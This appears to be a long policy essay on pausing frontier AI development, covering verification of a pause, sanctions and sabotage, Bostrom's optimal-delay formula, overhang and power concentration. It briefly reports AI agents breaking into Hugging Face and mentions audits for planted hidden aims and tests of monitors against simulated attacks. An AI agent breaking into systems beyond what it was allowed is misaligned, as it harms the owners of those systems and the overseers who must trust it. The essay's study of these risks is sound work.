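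Inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, so their chance of catching a cheat within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For that chance to be at least 32%, *m* × *w* must be at least 0.383. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*. Neither country will give up more than the 1.5 units it gains from cooperating, so *m* can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056. The agreement therefore works only if the countries have at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or about 6.9 months, to catch a cheat.

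The time available shrinks because both countries keep adding chips during the pause, even though neither uses them to build stronger models. A country that starts cheating later therefore has more chips to use. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated from the start. It would need 8.6 months if it began a year into the pause, and 5.7 if it began after two years. The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months 18.9 months into the pause, and from then on the burden of effective monitoring outweighs the value of cooperation.

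| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

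Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, which gives both countries more to lose by breaking it. With cheaper monitoring, cooperation holds until too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheating country to catch up.

The exact dates mean little, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration. He assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that the leader's own cheating would always take 12 months to become decisive. If that time also shrank as compute grew, cooperation would end at month 12.4. He also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in his simulation the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. His assumption that compute doubles every six months, or grows fourfold a year, is more realistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)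 puts the growth in training compute for the largest models at fivefold a year.

Detection in this model is also weaker than a frightened government would want. A 32% chance of being caught makes cheating unprofitable, but a country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for in the main example.

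Gan's general point is more convincing than his dates. A pause that leaves chip factories running gets harder to police every month, even if nobody cheats. An agreement that also stopped the number of chips from growing would avoid this particular problem. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets factories keep making AI chips, so its inspections would need to get faster or cheaper over time.

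### Approving further development

Unless a halt is permanent, someone must eventually decide that development can resume. If an international body made that decision, the United States and China would each fear that it would leak their methods to the other. Carlsmith adds that a leak could also help any secret project do more with its hidden chips, so the approval process could shorten the time the restrictions would hold.

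Technology could solve part of this problem. Some chips have a sealed area that runs only code both sides have approved and hides each side's data from the other. Chinese evaluators could test an American model there and see its scores without seeing its weights, and the American developer would not see the test questions. The evaluators would also need proof that the developer had not swapped in a safer model for the test. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of this soon, but doubted existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

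Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed instruments that could check the plutonium from a warhead and display only a green or red light, without revealing the warhead's design. The governments never put the system into use.

A system for approving AI models would be harder to design without an accepted safety test. To make a convincing safety case, a developer would probably have to reveal how it trained the model and what researchers found in the model's internal workings, which is the information the developer most wants to hide.

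Governments could get around this by sharing all their methods, though the leading country would lose its advantage. They could also leave the judgement to experts from countries that both sides trust, if any exist. Or they could raise the training limit for everyone by a small amount each year. Nobody would have to reveal much, but the limit would rise on a fixed schedule, regardless of the evidence of safety.

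### Sanctions, sabotage and the danger of war

Detection deters cheating only if other countries can respond in time. Because few companies make advanced chips, members of an agreement could cut a violator off from new ones. But the violator's existing chips would keep working, and sanctions are usually slow. North Korea has expanded its nuclear arsenal through almost twenty years of UN sanctions. If a violator needed only 6 to 12 months to catch up, sanctions would help mainly as a threat made in advance.

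In Gan's model, a country that catches its rival cheating responds by restarting its own development, which requires no attack. However, the threat to restart has to be believable. A government that thought an open race would very probably end in catastrophe might prefer to keep waiting anyway. When Gan sets the risk of catastrophe in a race at 80%, the threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

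Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher deterrent in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect that if one country tried to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spying and cyberattacks on training runs, and go as far as bombing data centres. Since every country would know that its own project was vulnerable, none would have much reason to try for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

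Carlsmith sees an advantage in a deterrent that could emerge from existing rivalries without a treaty, but he thinks it would be "dangerously unstable", partly because countries might learn to defend their projects. The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weak because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas progress towards superintelligence is gradual, and a government would have to guess when a rival had gone too far. Sabotage may gain little time. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. If an attack on a data centre killed people in a country with nuclear weapons, that country might retaliate in ways that neither side could control.

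Threats of sabotage could also undermine inspections. An accurate register of data centres would also be a list of targets, so a government that feared an attack would have a reason to hide or bury some of its chips. Carlsmith suggests that countries could instead agree to build their data centres in places that are easy to attack, so that each could stop the other if cooperation failed. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability when they gave up most of their missile defences in 1972. But each had already come to accept the threat of the other's missiles, and neither the United States nor China has accepted that its data centres should be exposed to attack.

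### How long a halt could hold

A slowdown of a few months among known companies in one country would need few of these tools, because the government could search their offices and prosecute offenders. An international halt would be much harder to check and enforce. Carlsmith guesses that a large group of committed countries could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but he doubts that they could do so for decades.

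A halt of one to three years seems plausible if the United States and China both wanted it and admitted inspectors. That length fits most of the newer estimates of how long a project with 1% to 10% of the leader's compute would take to catch up, and inspectors could start with methods that already exist. A ten-year halt would probably require governments to stop the growth in the number of chips, slow research to a small fraction of its present speed, and keep models that can do AI research away from unmonitored chips. Scher and colleagues concede that a country that left their proposed agreement with its chips intact might catch up quickly. If members dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but few governments would accept that loss.

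Governments could test much of the verification system before relying on it. Friendly countries could each hide several clusters of between 100 and 10,000 chips and give foreign inspectors six months to find them. The results would show how small a cluster has to be to escape detection. A skilled team could also try to complete a banned training run in a monitored data centre without setting off an alarm.

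Inspectors could also compare the factories' production records with the chips they had physically counted. A gap of even 1% of the world's 20.2 million chips would leave about 200,000 unaccounted for. That many H100s working together could perform 10^26 FLOP in less than a week. A single site holding them all would be visible from space, but twenty smaller sites holding the same chips might not be.

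Once a halt began, the most useful measurement would be how fast methods improved. Every few months, evaluators could test the best model anyone had trained within a fixed compute limit. If the compute needed for a given score kept halving every four months, the research ban would be failing. A project with 10% of the leaders' compute could then match the best models from before the halt in about one year, and a project with 1% could do so in about two.

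## Whether the time gained would be worth its costs

Even a delay that governments could enforce would be worth little if nobody used it well. Amodei writes that the question about pausing in 2023 was always "what would you do with the extra time?", and he thinks it had no good answer when models were so limited. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when developers don't.

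### What a year or two could be used for

Some safety work, such as checking Anthropic's thousands of training environments for faults, mainly needs time and attention. Other work, such as reliably diagnosing a model's faults from its internals, needs scientific advances. Amodei expected such diagnosis to become possible between 2030 and 2035. On that timeline, a two-year delay that began now would end before the advance came, unless AI sped up the research.

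Carlsmith is counting on AI to do alignment research, because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow. Automated researchers would need chips and access to capable models during a slowdown, and someone would first have to make sure they could be trusted. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI would instead use the time to make people intelligent enough to solve alignment. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade. Copying human brains into software might eventually be quicker, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. People often disagree about how long a pause should last because they disagree about which of these plans would work.

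Companies could also use a delay to protect their models from theft, and the owners of other software could fix the flaws that models like Mythos Preview have found. Governments could build the missing inspection tools. A year is long enough for a legislature to pass a law or a citizens' assembly to report, though arms-control treaties have often taken much longer.

Much of this work needs people who now spend their time making models more capable. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving describes a pause by a single company that would free them to do it. The company would move staff to alignment and product work, and would resume training if its pause did not persuade others to follow.

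### How long a delay pays for people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well and gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about another 1,400 years on average. On these assumptions, building it immediately would give them a higher life expectancy than never building it, as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%.

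Nobody has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom also works out how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. Each year of waiting exposes people to other causes of death but lowers the risk from AI. In his basic model, the two effects balance after

delay = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone if a company launched it today, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. The yearly risk of death is *m*₀ without superintelligence (1/40) and *m*₁ with it (1/1,400). If the AI risk falls by a tenth each year, *r* is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. A negative result means that waiting doesn't pay at all. The formula gives these delays:

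| AI risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are worthwhile only when the risk is high and safety research advances slowly or moderately. If research advances quickly, further waiting soon becomes unnecessary, and if it advances very slowly, waiting usually improves safety too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime.

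Other assumptions can lengthen or shorten the delay. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the 8-month delay in the table becomes 2.6 years. If superintelligence would also make life much better, the delay should be shorter. The old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so giving their interests extra weight shortens the delay too.

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study, and then slow down as they run out of easy problems. He therefore recommends developing AI quickly and pausing just before full deployment, probably for a few months or years.

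That advice assumes a company can hold a dangerous system safely while studying it. OpenAI had no plans to release one of the models that broke into Hugging Face, so a system may become dangerous before Bostrom's pause would begin. Waiting for the last safe moment also requires someone to recognise it. *AI pause the case for ASAP* disputes several common reasons for saving a pause until later, including the idea that society has a limited amount of "pausing credit".

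The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly a case for rushing. In *Full speed ahead* he calls accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy. The analysis also leaves out everyone not yet born, and including them changes the answer a great deal.

### Counting future people

Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's yearly death rate of 1/40, or 2.5%, is too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Bostrom's model spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people alive today are fairly young and will probably die decades from now, so 0.75% is the better figure for a delay of a few years.

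Suppose a year's delay reduced the chance of AI killing everyone from 10% to 8%. On average that would save 2% of 8 billion people, or 160 million lives. At most 60 million people would die during that year who might have lived if superintelligence had come sooner, so the delay would be worth it. If the delay reduced the risk only to 9.5%, it would save 40 million lives on average, and people now alive would be better off without it.

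Future generations would still benefit from the smaller reduction. What matters most for them is that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe, one that wipes it out or permanently ruins its prospects. Carlsmith puts the risk of such a catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, at about 0.1% a year. Cutting the AI risk by half a percentage point would remove five times as much risk as those other causes pose in a year.

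Putting Carlsmith's rates into Bostrom's formula shows how much depends on whose interests count. In each row, the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year:

| Whose survival counts | Yearly risk from other causes | Best delay | AI risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive (Bostrom's death rate) | 2.5% | 8 months | 19% |
| People now alive (Carlsmith's death rate) | 0.75% | 11 years | 6% |
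| Humanity as a whole | 0.1% | 29 years | 1% |

The longer delays are too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age and safety research probably won't keep cutting the risk by a tenth every year. Carlsmith expects the easiest gains in safety to come first. He thinks a delay of at least a few years would probably be worthwhile, but perhaps not a delay of decades.

Waiting until AI is almost certainly safe can be a mistake, even for humanity as a whole. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. In one scenario, if safety work cut the AI risk by only 2% a year, the best time to launch would come when the risk was still about 5%. Binder also warns that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks than humanity should. For example,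 an elderly executive who wanted to live for centuries would have a reason to hurry that most of the public does not share.

The world could also become more dangerous during a delay, for example if existing AI made biological weapons easier to build. If the risk from other causes rose to 1% a year, the best delay for humanity would shrink from 29 years to 8. But safer kinds of AI might reduce those risks, which would make waiting less dangerous.

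### Benefits forgone

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI cures most major diseases, as Amodei expects, every delay will mean that some people die of diseases it would otherwise have cured in time.

Kapoor and colleagues emphasise that clinical trials are slow, but delaying superintelligence would still delay the treatments it led to. If those treatments would take five years to reach patients after superintelligence arrived, delaying it by a year would mean patients got them a year later.

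But a slowdown wouldn't have to delay every benefit of AI. Researchers could keep using existing models and build specialised ones for medicine, though Carlsmith expects such tools to provide fewer of these benefits than advocates like Aguirre hope. The harm from a delay therefore depends on how many treatments need the most capable general systems, and no one has a good estimate of that. Those systems would save lives only if their developers kept control of them.

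### Overhang

During a pause on training new models, factories could keep making chips and researchers could keep improving methods. Bostrom warns that developers might use this accumulated capacity, or overhang, all at once when the pause ended, making AI advance explosively. If each year the chip supply doubled and better methods made each chip three times as effective, developers would have (2 × 3)² = 36 times as much effective compute after a two-year pause as when it began.

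Even then, the jump would probably leave developers slightly short of where they would have been without a pause, because they would have learned less along the way. Overhang is therefore unlikely to make dangerous AI arrive earlier. Its harm comes from skipping the intermediate models, which would have exposed problems while the stakes were lower and given society time to adapt.

Governments could reduce that harm by ending the pause gradually. If they allowed training compute to double every three months and tested each new generation, developers would use up a 36-fold overhang in about 15 months. A developer outside the governments' control would not have to follow that schedule. Capping research or chip production would prevent much of the overhang from building up, but a delay to pretraining alone, like Anthropic's, does little to prevent it.

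### Whether safety research would stall

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that safety researchers need new models to study. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, they had nothing close to a general intelligence to experiment on, so they relied on theory and small experiments, which achieved little. Belrose expected a pause to bring back those conditions and let wrong ideas survive because nobody could test them.

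Later events support part of this argument. GPT-4, the best model available when Belrose wrote, could not have done what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. If development had stopped in 2023, researchers would have had no such incident to study.

Belrose's objection is weaker against a pause now, because researchers seem to be struggling to keep up with the models they already have. Anthropic's first search missed a break-in, and METR's findings came late. A year without new models would help researchers catch up. After several years, they might run out of useful experiments, and the objection would apply again.

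Belrose was also encouraged by progress in training chatbots with human feedback, and put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misalignment at 1–2%. The break-in shows that years of work on such methods had not made the agents reliably safe, though it doesn't disprove Belrose's estimate.

### Over-regulation and pauses that never end

A short pause in AI could last much longer than planned, as Germany's three-month nuclear closure did. Bostrom suggests that governments might keep postponing the launch of superintelligence because the danger would always feel immediate and the benefits distant, much as a person who means to swim may stand at the edge of cold water and keep putting it off.

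In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause could lead to the same result for economic reasons: AI progress depends on huge investment, which would be hard to restart once it stopped. A pause would then probably become an AI winter, a period when money leaves the field. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than even a moderate existential risk.

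Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that AI development would stay stopped for an extremely long time. She compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people will remember that they want it.

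Grace's argument is stronger, because another AI winter would end. Investors left AI in the 1970s and the late 1980s and came back both times, and today's companies have working products to show them. A ten-year winter would still be very bad for people now alive, since about 600 million people would die during it, and safe superintelligence might have saved some of them.

The fear of a permanent halt also conflicts with the fear that nobody could enforce one. Carlsmith thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but doubts that humanity could stick to such a decision. Similarly, the overhang objection depends on chips piling up for years, which would not happen if investors had stopped paying for them. A critic can raise these objections against different pauses, but they can't all be strong objections to the same one.

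Grace thinks it is far more important to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping AI too much, and that badly designed rules will often just slow AI down unintentionally. Her view makes sense if the risk is high and delay does fairly little harm, as in Carlsmith's figures for humanity as a whole. It is much less persuasive on Bostrom's assumptions, where a few unnecessary years of delay do great harm.

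Bad rules can also do harm in other ways. Bostrom worries that paperwork could replace real safety work, and that national security exemptions could push AI development into the military, where outsiders see less of it. Grace's argument supports accepting a rule that slows AI too much, but not rules like these.

### Power in the hands of whoever controls the brake

Carlsmith's greatest worry about slowing AI is that it could concentrate power. He worries less about national regulators, which can stop work without controlling it, as the US Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aeroplane without owning an airline. There is no neutral authority to do this between countries. If governments merged AI development into one project, or a single country used its military strength to stop everyone else, whoever had the power to stop development would also control the technology.

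Belrose guessed that a successful global pause would have a 30–40% chance of leading to tyranny. If the risk from misalignment is only 1–2%, a pause would be much more dangerous than the problem it was meant to prevent. But Belrose assumed that a pause would very probably require some form of global government, and nuclear inspectors have worked in many countries for decades without creating one. If the risk from misalignment were 20%, and a pause could be enforced through inspections under an ordinary treaty, pausing could be the safer choice.

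Unrestrained development could also concentrate power, by letting one company or country gain a decisive lead. Carlsmith suggests that designers of an international system could divide authority among several bodies, make their work transparent and give their powers an expiry date. These measures would reduce the risk that restrictions concentrate power. That risk grows with the length and reach of the restrictions, so it is very small for a 60-day waiting period under American law.

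### Ground lost to authoritarian states

If the United States slowed AI development and China did not, the American lead, which is only months long, would shrink or disappear. Carlsmith thinks people worried about AI safety are often too reluctant to admit that this matters. An authoritarian government with much better AI than its rivals might gain permanent military and economic dominance.

Suppose slowing down alone for six months cut the risk of an AI takeover by 3 percentage points but raised the risk of permanent authoritarian rule by 5. The slowdown would be worthwhile only for someone who thought such rule less than 60% as bad as a takeover. Someone who expected a takeover to kill everyone might accept that trade. If the slowdown raised the risk of permanent authoritarian rule by only 1 point, almost anyone who feared a takeover would accept it.

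An agreement that bound both countries would avoid most of this loss, because it could leave each roughly where it stood. Without one, Irving's conditional pause would limit the loss, since a company would resume training if its rivals kept going. But Irving admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were pausing too, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

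### Which measurements would matter most

Two unknown quantities affect the answer more than most others. One is how fast safety work reduces the risk from AI, and the other is how long a policy can really delay the most dangerous systems. If the risk starts at 20%, delays of two months and one year would reduce it by these amounts:

| Yearly progress in safety | Two-month delay | One-year delay |
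|---|---|---|
| Risk falls 2% a year | 0.07 points | 0.4 points |
| Risk falls 10% a year | 0.35 points | 2 points |
| Risk falls 50% a year | 2.2 points | 10 points |
| *People now alive who die meanwhile* | *0.13%* | *0.75%* |

For people now alive, neither delay is worthwhile in the top row, but both are in the two rows below it. For humanity as a whole, both are worthwhile in every row. If progress is fast enough, a two-month delay would gain more safety than a year-long delay with progress at a fifth of that speed. The two delay lengths roughly match Lifland's estimate for a 60- to 90-day waiting period and Larsen and Dean's estimate for a strict cap on research compute.

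Researchers could track progress in safety, although nobody can directly measure the chance of an AI takeover. Each year they could plant hidden aims in some models and count how many of those aims outside auditors find. They could also repeat Anthropic's trials of a monitor against simulated attacks, using the best attackers available each time. If monitors improved only against old models, safety research would be falling behind.

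A pause would make this easier to measure because the models would stay the same. If six months of concentrated work on one set of models halved the number of planted faults that auditors missed, a longer delay would look much more valuable. If the number barely changed, researchers would need a better plan for using the time before asking for more.
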